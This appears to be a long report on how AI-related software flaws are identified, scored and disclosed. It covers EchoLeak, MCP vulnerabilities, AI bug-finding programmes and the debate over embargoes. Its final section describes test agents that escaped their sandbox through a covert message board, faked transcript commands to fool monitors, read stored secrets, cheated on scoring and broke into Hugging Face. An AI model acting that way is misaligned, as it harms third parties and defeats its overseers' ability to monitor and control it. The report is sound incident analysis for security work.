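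The record is also hard to find by type. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general class for injection flaws in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software weaknesses. The list already had a specific class for prompt injection, and a search for that class will miss EchoLeak. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes a GitLab flaw under the specific class, CVE-2024-3303, which let attackers extract a private issue and was published four months before EchoLeak.

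A similar flaw in ChatGPT might have received no identifier. OpenAI, which is a CNA for its own products, generally assigns identifiers for flaws in software it distributes but not for flaws on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). This seems to conflict with the ban on refusing an identifier because a product is in the cloud, though "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Once such a flaw was public, the finder could ask a Root to decide, because OpenAI has already announced the refusal in its policy.

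People disagree more about whether weaknesses in models should get identifiers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model that answers a manipulative prompt is doing what it was trained to do, and that any flaw lies in the application that gave strangers unrestricted access to the model or failed to check its output. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the fault is in the application that passes unchecked text to a database, not in the database. It also doubts that an identifier would help if it only restated that all models are vulnerable to a known kind of attack.

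The argument works well for jailbreaks. OpenAI excludes them from its CVE policy, and the CVE rules advise against treating a way around an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that the programme's AI working group had reached a similar view by October 2025, while drafting guidance for companies that release AI products. The group found that most issues arise in applications of models and few in the models themselves.

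NVIDIA's objection to identifiers that restate a known kind of attack is weaker. SQL injection is also a known kind of attack, but each instance gets its own identifier because each has its own fix. A better test for giving a model an identifier is whether users can replace its particular weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with a safer set. NVIDIA's own exception passes this test. It accepts that a model may warrant an identifier if an attacker has poisoned its training data to plant a backdoor, because users can then identify the bad file and stop using it.

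A specification flaw gets a single identifier if developers can't follow the specification safely. If they can, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier. A CNA that isn't sure which case applies should also assign one to each product.

Under this rule, each A2A agent that doesn't check who owns a conversation would need its own identifier, while the loss of identity in delegation is a better candidate for a single shared identifier. The behaviour of MCP's stdio transport resembles the conversation flaw, so the rule supports giving identifiers to the individual products OX reported and not to the SDK behaviour.

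### Two scores for EchoLeak

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS severity score of 9.3, while NVD gave it 7.5. Both used CVSS version 3.1 and agreed that an attacker needed no login and no action by the victim, but they rated two other metrics differently.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm reach beyond the flawed component? | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
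| Exploitability score | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Impact score | 4.72 | 3.60 |
| Final score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

NVD's impact score is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, where 0.56 is the weight for a high loss of confidentiality. Adding the exploitability score gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft rated the loss of integrity as low, which has a weight of 0.22, so the combined loss is 1 − (0.44 × 0.78), or 0.657. CVSS uses a different impact formula when the harm spreads to other components. The impact is 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029), or 4.72, after a correction too small to matter here. CVSS then adds the exploitability score of 3.89 and multiplies the sum by 1.08, which gives 9.3.

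The question about other components matters most. Changing only that answer would raise NVD's score to 8.6. Either answer is defensible, because the stolen documents may sit in SharePoint, outside Copilot, but Copilot already had permission to read them. Analysts will often face this choice when they score AI assistants, because such assistants are useful largely for reading other systems' data.

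Exploit forecasts can mislead more seriously. On 16 November 2026, EPSS gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of an exploit attempt within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of flaws. Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier, and customers run no old copies. A company that sorts its work by EPSS should first filter out records with the hosted-service tag, at least those for which the vendor has confirmed a fix.

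### What AIVSS adds

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for what an agent can do once a flaw lets an attacker in. An assessor rates the agent on ten characteristics, scoring each 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. The example ratings below are for Copilot when it was vulnerable to EchoLeak, and OWASP did not assign them.

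| Characteristic | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 0.5 | Searches and answers unprompted by an approval step, but makes few changes |
| Controls external tools | 0.5 | Reads widely, with limited power to act |
| Takes instructions in ordinary language | 1 | Its main interface |
| Uses broad context | 1 | Draws on email and documents |
| Responds differently to the same input | 0.5 | Wording and sources can vary |
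| Is hard to audit | 0.5 | Shows sources but not its full reasoning |
| Remembers earlier sessions | 0.5 | Keeps chat histories |
| Takes on different identities | 0.5 | Uses each user's permissions |
| Works with other agents | 0 | Not needed for this attack |
| Changes its own code or instructions | 0 | Not needed for this attack |

The ratings add up to 5 out of 10. Spektion, a security company, says that AIVSS combines the agent's risk score with a base score from CVSS version 4.0, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. EchoLeak's record has only version 3.1 scores, so there is no published version 4.0 base score for calculating a full AIVSS score to compare with Microsoft's 9.3.

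Six of the ten ratings are 0.5, so an assessor who rounded them all down would get a total of 2, and one who rounded them all up would get 8. The ratings also describe the agent more than the flaw, so two different bugs in Copilot would receive nearly the same ratings.

That makes AIVSS more useful inside a company than in a public record. The financial assistant in Unit 42's test could buy shares and took requests from another agent, so it would score higher than Copilot on tool use and interaction with other agents. A company that ran both could reasonably fix the same bug in the financial assistant first. AIVSS was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026, and vendors would do better to keep publishing CVSS scores and explaining how they reached them.

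### The first 24 MCP records

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, tried to collect every CVE record about MCP published between January 2025 and February 2026. Their search for the protocol's name and initials returned 119 records, and 108 remained after they removed duplicates and records that CNAs had reserved or rejected. They then excluded 72 in which "MCP" meant something else, such as a chip package or a Linux driver, eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing, and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

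Each record was then labelled by type of flaw, affected component and root cause. The labels show whether a flaw is in a server, client or SDK, but not which line of code contains it. Links to the code changes that fixed each flaw are planned for later versions. The six case studies rely on vendors' descriptions of their fixes.

| Type of flaw | Servers | Clients and SDKs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
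| Command injection | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Remote code execution | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Other types | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 24 |

Eighteen of the 24 flaws involved poor input checking, and 21 were rated high or critical. He and colleagues labelled eight of the 13 client and SDK flaws as command injection or remote code execution, and only path traversal was confined to servers. These labels don't support their suggestion that client and SDK flaws tend to involve logins, passwords and web connections, while servers have the classic programming errors.

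The dates are no more reliable. Twenty records gave only a year, and the dataset dates them all 1 January. He and colleagues recognise that this explains the 14 records in January 2025, but they treat the seven in January 2026 as a burst of discoveries, even though at least six of them must also have had only a year.

Some well-known flaws are missing too. He and colleagues say they kept every known high-severity MCP case from public advisories, but their 24 cases don't include the MCP Inspector flaw, which they call critical elsewhere in the paper. Sun and colleagues obtained 67 identifiers from a single project, so the 24 cases are weak evidence of how many MCP flaws exist. The dataset is better evidence of what people report. It has no category for prompt injection or malicious tool descriptions, although both are well-known ways to attack MCP applications.

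### What other databases record

CVE records have no reliable label for AI flaws. For *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on models. Other databases are designed around AI, such as the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* describes as a taxonomy of AI failures by stage of development.

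| Database | What it records | How it might describe EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a named product | Injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot that discloses information |
| AVID | A kind of AI failure and when it arises | A deployed assistant that fails to separate outside text from instructions |
| MITRE ATLAS | The steps of an attack | Prompt injection, followed by theft of data |

A company checking whether it is exposed needs the CVE record. A developer designing a new assistant would learn more from AVID, and a team writing detection rules would learn more from ATLAS. An advisory could usefully refer to all three. However, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds existing classifications of AI flaws incomplete or inconsistent, so two vendors might describe the same attack differently.

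### The CVE programme in late 2026

Forecasts of the year's new CVEs were far too low. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that in February FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, predicted a record 50,000. Jerry Gamblin, a vulnerability researcher, later predicted 70,135. By mid-November, with seven weeks of the year left, VulnCheck had counted twice as many as FIRST predicted and 43% more than Gamblin did.

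Gamblin doesn't regard the growth as a disaster, and argued at a forum in July that CVE exists to name flaws and that more organisations now report them. But it still creates work for the people who assign the names. Daniel Larson of CISA described the strain on CNAs of last resort, which handle flaws that no other CNA covers. According to his account, summarised in CVE Program (2026), their queues are growing, and they may have to deal with incomplete technical details, an overloaded vendor or an abandoned project with no clear owner.

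NVD's analysts gave EchoLeak a second score, which showed how much the severity score depended on one question. NIST now scores only priority cases, so a similar flaw in a less prominent assistant might have only the vendor's score.

The programme's funding, which nearly ended in 2025, is also hard to assess. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a board member's freedom of information request about MITRE's work and payment, which the government denied because the request lacked detail. The programme should be able to tell its board what it costs, since other countries and companies rely on it.

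### Should a specialist assign agent flaws?

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI security arm, the CSAI Foundation, became a CNA in 2026. TechInformed reports that its scope initially covers only "vulnerabilities in our software tools", so it could not assign an identifier to any of the flaws described so far. It also plans research and projects on coordinating the handling of agent flaws. It has taken over two open specifications for controlling agents, one of which checks each action before the agent carries it out and keeps a record that is hard to alter.

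The best reason to give a specialist CNA a wider scope is the routing problem Larson described. An attack on a chain of agents may involve a model, two SDKs and several companies. A specialist could work out which of them has a flaw and whether the specification needs a separate identifier. The rules also allow for such a role, because a Root can direct any CNA with a suitable scope to act when a vendor refuses. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours building AI standards into the CVE programme, and a specialist CNA would do that without creating a rival numbering system.

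However, a specialist would usually have to wait for the vendor's CNA, and another authority with an overlapping scope could add duplicate records. One specialist, the AI security company HiddenLayer, is already a CNA. The CVE Program has been cautious with other newcomers. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's products for an initial six months. They can't do so if the vendor is a CNA, and otherwise they must give the vendor 72 hours to choose a CNA.

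CSAI could reasonably start by assigning identifiers to publicly known agent flaws that vendors have declined to identify, with a Root approving each batch. That would test CSAI's judgement without adding another party to ordinary reports. Clear examples from the AI working group would probably help more people sooner, because every CNA could use them to decide whether a flaw like EchoLeak needs an identifier.

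## Disclosure when AI systems find the flaws

AI companies now use their own models to search other people's software for flaws, and the models find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Anthropic and OpenAI run large programmes of this kind. Anthropic has published detailed records of its reports, and OpenAI has published a plan for handling a single flaw that affects much of the internet.

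### How Anthropic checks and reports findings

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws that its Claude models had found in open-source software. A candidate is a distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has yet checked. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, reproducing each problem and rating its severity, and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real. That rate includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it overstates the share of findings that are useful to them.

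The models were less reliable at rating severity. In May, Anthropic reported results for 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical.

Maintainers receive either a report from an outside firm that has confirmed the bug or a finding sent directly by Anthropic without that independent check. Direct reports made up 3,225 of the 5,087 sent by November, or 63%, and Anthropic warns that they may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy statement that a human security researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every report. Anthropic's own staff may have checked some of the 3,225.

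Under the same policy, Anthropic labels reports that come from AI and includes a proposed patch if it has one. It also tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

All the reports so far fall under Anthropic's older deadlines, because the shorter ones apply only from January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish 90 days after a report or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, and generally holds back full technical details for 45 days after a patch. The 90 days start with the report, so they don't include the time a finding spends waiting for review, which may be long. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after their checks. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or not worth reporting, but Anthropic says many real bugs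 are still waiting because of limited capacity.

### What the patch rate measures

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the dashboard's first figures to oss-security, a mailing list where open-source developers discuss vulnerabilities.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
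| Reports without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share doubled in just over five months. New reports keep entering the total, and a maintainer who receives one at the end of October has hardly had time to read it by 2 November, so maintainers had not necessarily neglected the other seven-eighths. If Anthropic sends reports more quickly, the share can fall even while maintainers work faster.

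Some reports also give maintainers nothing to fix. An unchecked report can be wrong, and a maintainer may reasonably leave a real bug alone if attackers can't reach the code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported flaws fell between October and November, mainly because many reports duplicated Anthropic's other findings. Some maintainers had therefore received more than one report of the same bug. The number of patches is also uncertain, since Anthropic can count only the ones it knows about.

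Even among the 3,635 reports that maintainers had acknowledged, at most 17.3% had a patch, so there is a backlog. To measure how quickly flaws are patched, Anthropic could track all the reports it sent in one month and publish the share patched after 30, 60 and 90 days, with checked and unchecked reports counted separately.

### VulnCheck's criticism

The dashboard includes a ledger that lists, for each finding, a hash, which is a code computed from the finding's details. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash.

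VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity examined the ledger about three weeks after its launch in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He found only 27 fixed flaws listed, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 would reach it within a month. The ledger also omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE Anthropic had named when it announced the project, and gave no CVSS details to explain its severity ratings.

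Garrity thought the policy contradicted itself because it promised both to share details when a patch came out and to wait 45 days. He calculated that Anthropic had reported 6.9% of its candidate flaws in about 60 days and, at that rate, would need about 2.4 years to get through them all. Other people would probably find many of the same flaws in that time.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to Garrity directly, but it has addressed some of his complaints. By November, the dashboard included CVE-2026-4747 and 94 other public CVE records. It still gave severity as one of four levels, without the CVSS answers used to determine it. The two clauses about patches are compatible if Anthropic means to publish a basic notice first and full technical details later. Its new policy keeps both clauses with shorter periods, but could have made this clearer.

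Later figures support Garrity's concern about the backlog. By November, Anthropic had reported a larger share of its candidates (13.4%), but the number it hadn't reported had grown from about 21,400 to 32,900. Many of those may be rejected on review.

The 95 public CVE records mostly cover older software such as LibreOffice, the network analyser Wireshark and the remote desktop program FreeRDP. None is for a model server, an AI workflow builder or an agent SDK, though a few cover flaws that affect AI servers indirectly, including some in the Linux kernel and in runc, a program that starts containers. AI software may still be among the 680 projects, because Anthropic doesn't name a project until the disclosure period for a flaw ends.

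### Patch the Planet and the PHP flaws

OpenAI's programme, Patch the Planet, began in June 2026. OpenAI says that each engagement starts by consulting the maintainer, and that security engineers review findings before the maintainer sees them. The engineers then help write patches and tests. Trail of Bits, a security firm, put its whole research organisation to work on the programme. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week's work found hundreds of bugs and produced 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 issues across 19 projects. These figures don't show how many flaws maintainers fixed, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's.

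The programme's most serious public case involved PHP, a language that runs many websites. Calif, a security firm working with OpenAI, used the GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a critical flaw in it. The cloud security company Wiz independently found that flaw and a second one. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports the flaws in 70% of websites, but that figure is probably the share of sites that use PHP, not the share an attacker could have entered.

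According to Wiz's timeline, quoted in Willison (2026), Wiz found the first of two flaws in PHP on 19 August and confirmed within two days that a stranger could use it to run code on the website systems Drupal and WordPress. Wiz reported both on 24 August. PHP's maintainers acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released patches on 21 October, 58 days after Wiz reported the flaws.

OpenAI turned its experience with PHP into a five-stage plan for flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the stages:

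| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm and repair | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and write and test a fix |
| 2. Give some organisations a head start | Distributors adapt the fix for older releases, hosting companies test temporary protections, and security vendors write rules to block attacks |
| 3. Involve governments | For PHP, these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force, CISA and international partners |
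| 4. Widen the circle | Once the fix and publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators |
| 5. Publish | Maintainers release the patch, and the responders publish guidance and help operators install it |

The first stage includes using AI models to look for ways around the new patch. A similar check could have revealed that the first supposed fix for the March 2026 Langflow flaw left the attack working.

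The middle stages carry more risk of a leak because they add parties three times before the patch is public. Governments pose a difficulty because some use unpatched flaws for espionage. OpenAI would limit the risk by judging each organisation on its protective role, the time it needs to prepare and its ability to keep a secret. Each would receive only the details its work required, and the maintainers would make the final decision. The responders would reconsider the timetable if attackers began using the flaw, or if a leak or a revealing public patch exposed it.

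OpenAI hasn't decided how long such an embargo should last and has asked maintainers and operators for advice. The PHP case shows the risk of making it very short. If Wiz had used the 30-day deadline that Anthropic will apply to critical flaws, that deadline would have expired on 23 September, two days after PHP's maintainers acknowledged the reports. Anthropic's 14-day extension would have moved publication to 7 October, still two weeks before the patch. Anthropic can allow more time for exceptionally complex repairs and would probably have done so for PHP, but the maintainers would have depended on its discretion.

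A quicker acknowledgement would have helped too. Wiz waited 28 days for one, nearly half the embargo. Under Anthropic's policy, a coordinator would have entered the case after 15. (OpenAI describes a two-month response, so work on Calif's report may have started before PHP's maintainers answered Wiz.)

OpenAI has also asked whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch machines that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. This could help with abandoned servers, but it would mean breaking in to them, and a faulty patch could take down a working website.

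### The work of fixing

Maintainers divide their time between security reports and everything else a project needs. Filippo Valsorda, who formerly led security for the Go programming language, notes that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month in 2026.

In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft tried to make reports less burdensome by reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Two of the projects, the agent builder AutoGPT and the MCP library FastMCP, are AI software. The others are Caddy, Express, ImageMagick and Netty.

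商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the pilot. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then spent about two days on each project, reproducing each remaining flaw and working out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), far above Anthropic's 12.4%. But the pilot covered only six projects, all of which had received money from a GitHub security fund, and Microsoft's researchers had checked every report. The comparison suggests that checked reports with a proposed fix save maintainers time, though it can't show how much of the difference came from the reports themselves.

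Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached an official release. The other 41 protected few users, and any already in a project's public code could have helped attackers find the flaws.

An ImageMagick maintainer told the pilot's organisers that reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on the fix. At that rate, the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard would take between 2,500 and 5,100 hours to read and understand. ImageMagick also appears on that dashboard, so its maintainers have received reports from at least two companies' AI programmes.

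AI companies have started to pay for some of this work. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others funded in March 2026 to help maintainers sort the reports and fix the flaws. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner, introduced by Anthropic in October, that sends maintainers findings with proposed fixes. The proposed fixes should help, but maintainers still have to review them, and a project without time for its existing reports may not want more.

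### The dispute over embargoes

The flood of reports has led some maintainers to question whether they should keep flaws secret at all. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, raised the question on the oss-security mailing list. He was tempted to assume that if a researcher had found a flaw with a language model, anyone else could easily find it too, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo.

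Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, gave practical reasons the next day. His projects were receiving so many private reports that accidental leaks were becoming more common. A public report would let many more developers help with the fix. Some developers were also using public AI services to work on embargoed flaws, and he worried that the services might train on those conversations and reveal the flaws to others. Colleagues replied that new data takes about six months to reach a model, twice as long as his projects' maximum embargo of 90 days.

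Tarreau (2026), another maintainer in the discussion, had already changed his practice. He adds a fix to the code with a description that omits unnecessary details, then releases a new version. He thinks an embargo leaves users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem, and that an attacker can find it with a small model by running it several times. Coopersmith pointed to Linux kernel developers and the maintainers of several DNS servers who seemed to be adopting a similar practice.

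Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues more broadly that maintainers should feel free to ignore reports if other work would protect users better. He says maintainers used to owe finders a prompt answer and public credit because finders told them about a flaw and gave them time to fix it in secret. Now maintainers and attackers can both run models that find the same flaws. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and an unfamiliar outsider can't help much with that. He concedes that not everyone has the best models yet, but expects freely available ones to catch up within one to three months.

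Others in the industry think embargoes are still worthwhile. Writing for the Linux vendor Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI can't override the need for a process led by people and built on trust. On oss-security, Dahlman (2026) argues that AI has made flaws much cheaper to find but not equally cheap to fix, so publishing every report at once would only interrupt maintainers more often. He also distinguishes between a bug that a small model finds on a home computer and one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find.

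Valsorda is right that an unchecked report has lost much of its value. His argument about secrecy is weaker because it depends on his view that attackers probably find it as hard as maintainers do to tell real flaws from false ones. A public, confirmed report would remove that difficulty, as the Langflow advisory did in March 2026, when attacks began within about two days.

Tarreau's approach avoids this problem only if the release comes almost as soon as the fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml language, reports that about ten minutes after developers shared a fix publicly for discussion, a website began to receive probes that tried to reach files outside the permitted folder (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Such probes are common on the internet, so one case doesn't prove that anyone had read the fix. But if automated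 tools are watching public code, a vague description won't hide much from them.

His account is a better argument for preparing fixes in private, as in the Quayside example, than against embargoes, though it is sometimes treated as evidence against them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that he now considers embargoes less effective. Preparing a fix in private may take a day for a small library with one maintainer. PHP needed longer because hosting companies and distributors also had to prepare.

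### What evidence would settle it

Both sides depend on a guess about independent rediscovery, which happens when someone else finds the same flaw during the embargo. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, told the oss-security mailing list that separate groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. His evidence supports Stanley's position more than Red Hat's.

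Calif and Wiz each found one of the PHP flaws, the same one, but both used GPT-5.6 Sol, so their tools weren't independent. Two flaws in dnsmasq, a small network server, appear both on Anthropic's dashboard and in a list of OpenAI's finds published by The Hacker News (2026). Garrity mentions an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

Firefox is a less certain example. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers demonstrate previously unknown flaws, Mozilla patched a flaw found with GPT-5.5. Contestants then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries. Some may have been relying on the same flaw, but they could have had other reasons for withdrawing.

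However, ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack, wrote that Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate. The company benefits if its reports are seen as valuable, and a dozen is a small sample. It also said it wouldn't have reported one serious flaw if it had known OpenStack would make the report public. If other finders feel the same way, maintainers could receive fewer useful private reports after ending embargoes.

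These examples don't give a rate of rediscovery, because nobody has published how many embargoed flaws were found only once. Maintainers could calculate one by recording the date of each report and the model that found the flaw, then counting how many flaws were independently reported again within 30, 60 and 90 days. Even a modest monthly rate would add up over a long embargo. The results should separate flaws that cheap models can find from those that need an expensive search, since Dahlman's argument depends on that difference.

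Duplicate reports show only what honest finders discovered. To learn about attackers, companies that run honeypots could wait until each flaw becomes public, then search their old logs for attempts to exploit it during the embargo. Frequent early attacks would support Valsorda and Tarreau. If duplicate reports were common but early attacks rare, embargoes would still be protecting users, although shorter ones would be safer. The PHP case may fit that pattern, because two teams found the same flaw and OpenAI says AI found it before attackers did.

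Anthropic's ledger can't currently be used to measure how often different companies find the same flaw. Each hash covers the wording of the report and the time of discovery, so two companies that found the same flaw would publish different hashes. But Anthropic already marks a finding as a duplicate on its public record when someone else had reported the flaw separately. It could publish the number of those cases, with the dates of both reports, without revealing any flaw that is still secret.

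## The Hugging Face break-in and the duty to report incidents

AI models that search software for flaws usually leave the reporting to people. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found previously unknown flaws and used some of them to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reported one of the flaws the agents found to the software's maker before the break-in began. But Hugging Face didn't learn who had attacked it until 20 July, a week after the break-in.

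### Who knew what, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could all reach Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran internally to supply software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in earlier training runs had turned Artifactory into a message board in May and used it to get onto the internet.

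| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No response described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI took it offline, reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July |
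| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in, which had begun on 11 July | It removed the intruder, told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI read the notice | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI began an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their cases |
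| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

The credentials provided the link, because Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its intruder took them. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an account the agents used to store files on another company's service.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report weakens this claim, because the alert of 19 July concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was unaware of the break-in until Hugging Face published its notice. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI apparently learned of the break-in from Hugging Face and found evidence of its own role three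 days later.

### What monitoring saw of the agents' messages

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how ExploitGym was scored, so that they could cheat.

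OpenAI cleared the first message board on 5 July as a side effect of repairing Artifactory. Three days later, agents built another by writing messages in folder names. This required only the permissions that let them install packages.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from side effects of the agents' activity (a network scan, a crash and odd account requests), not from the messages themselves. OpenAI already monitored some models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), but mainly when staff used models for coding. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But during the investigation OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to detect these particular behaviours, so its claim is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch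 unfamiliar ones.

The responders on 27 June already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, so better detection alone wouldn't have been enough. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. The technical report concedes that earlier signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

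Staff may also have given earlier warnings. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a New York Times account of two employees who told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly to meet release dates.

The agents also interfered with the records that monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found that some had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained such fakes, all small. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that agents never altered the stored logs, but an unaltered log of a faked command would still mislead a reader. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says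 earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### How the companies shared evidence

Hugging Face published its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible. The notice describes the route the intruder took, the kinds of credentials it reached and the repairs already made. The company had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and wanted to use AI models to help sort them. Commercial models refused because the material looked like an attack, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

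On 27 July, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a technical timeline that left out working credentials and internal addresses. Other companies could use the timeline immediately. For example, the security company Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules its customers could turn on, many of which it already had.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and let three researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. This was unusually generous access to evidence about a company's own failure. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. It could remove any non-public information from their report, but the researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

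OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July onwards. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and they could not check its technical report before publication. Their work is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but the public has to rely largely on OpenAI to explain why three earlier warnings failed to stop the test.

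The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. An investigator would learn more about missed warnings if the company couldn't exclude its own response from the investigation.

### An incident is not a vulnerability

The July events required both a vulnerability disclosure and an incident report. Unlike the disclosure, an incident report covers what happened, who was affected and what people need to do.

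| | Vulnerability disclosure | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Flaws in Artifactory | The agents' actions and the accounts and data they reached |
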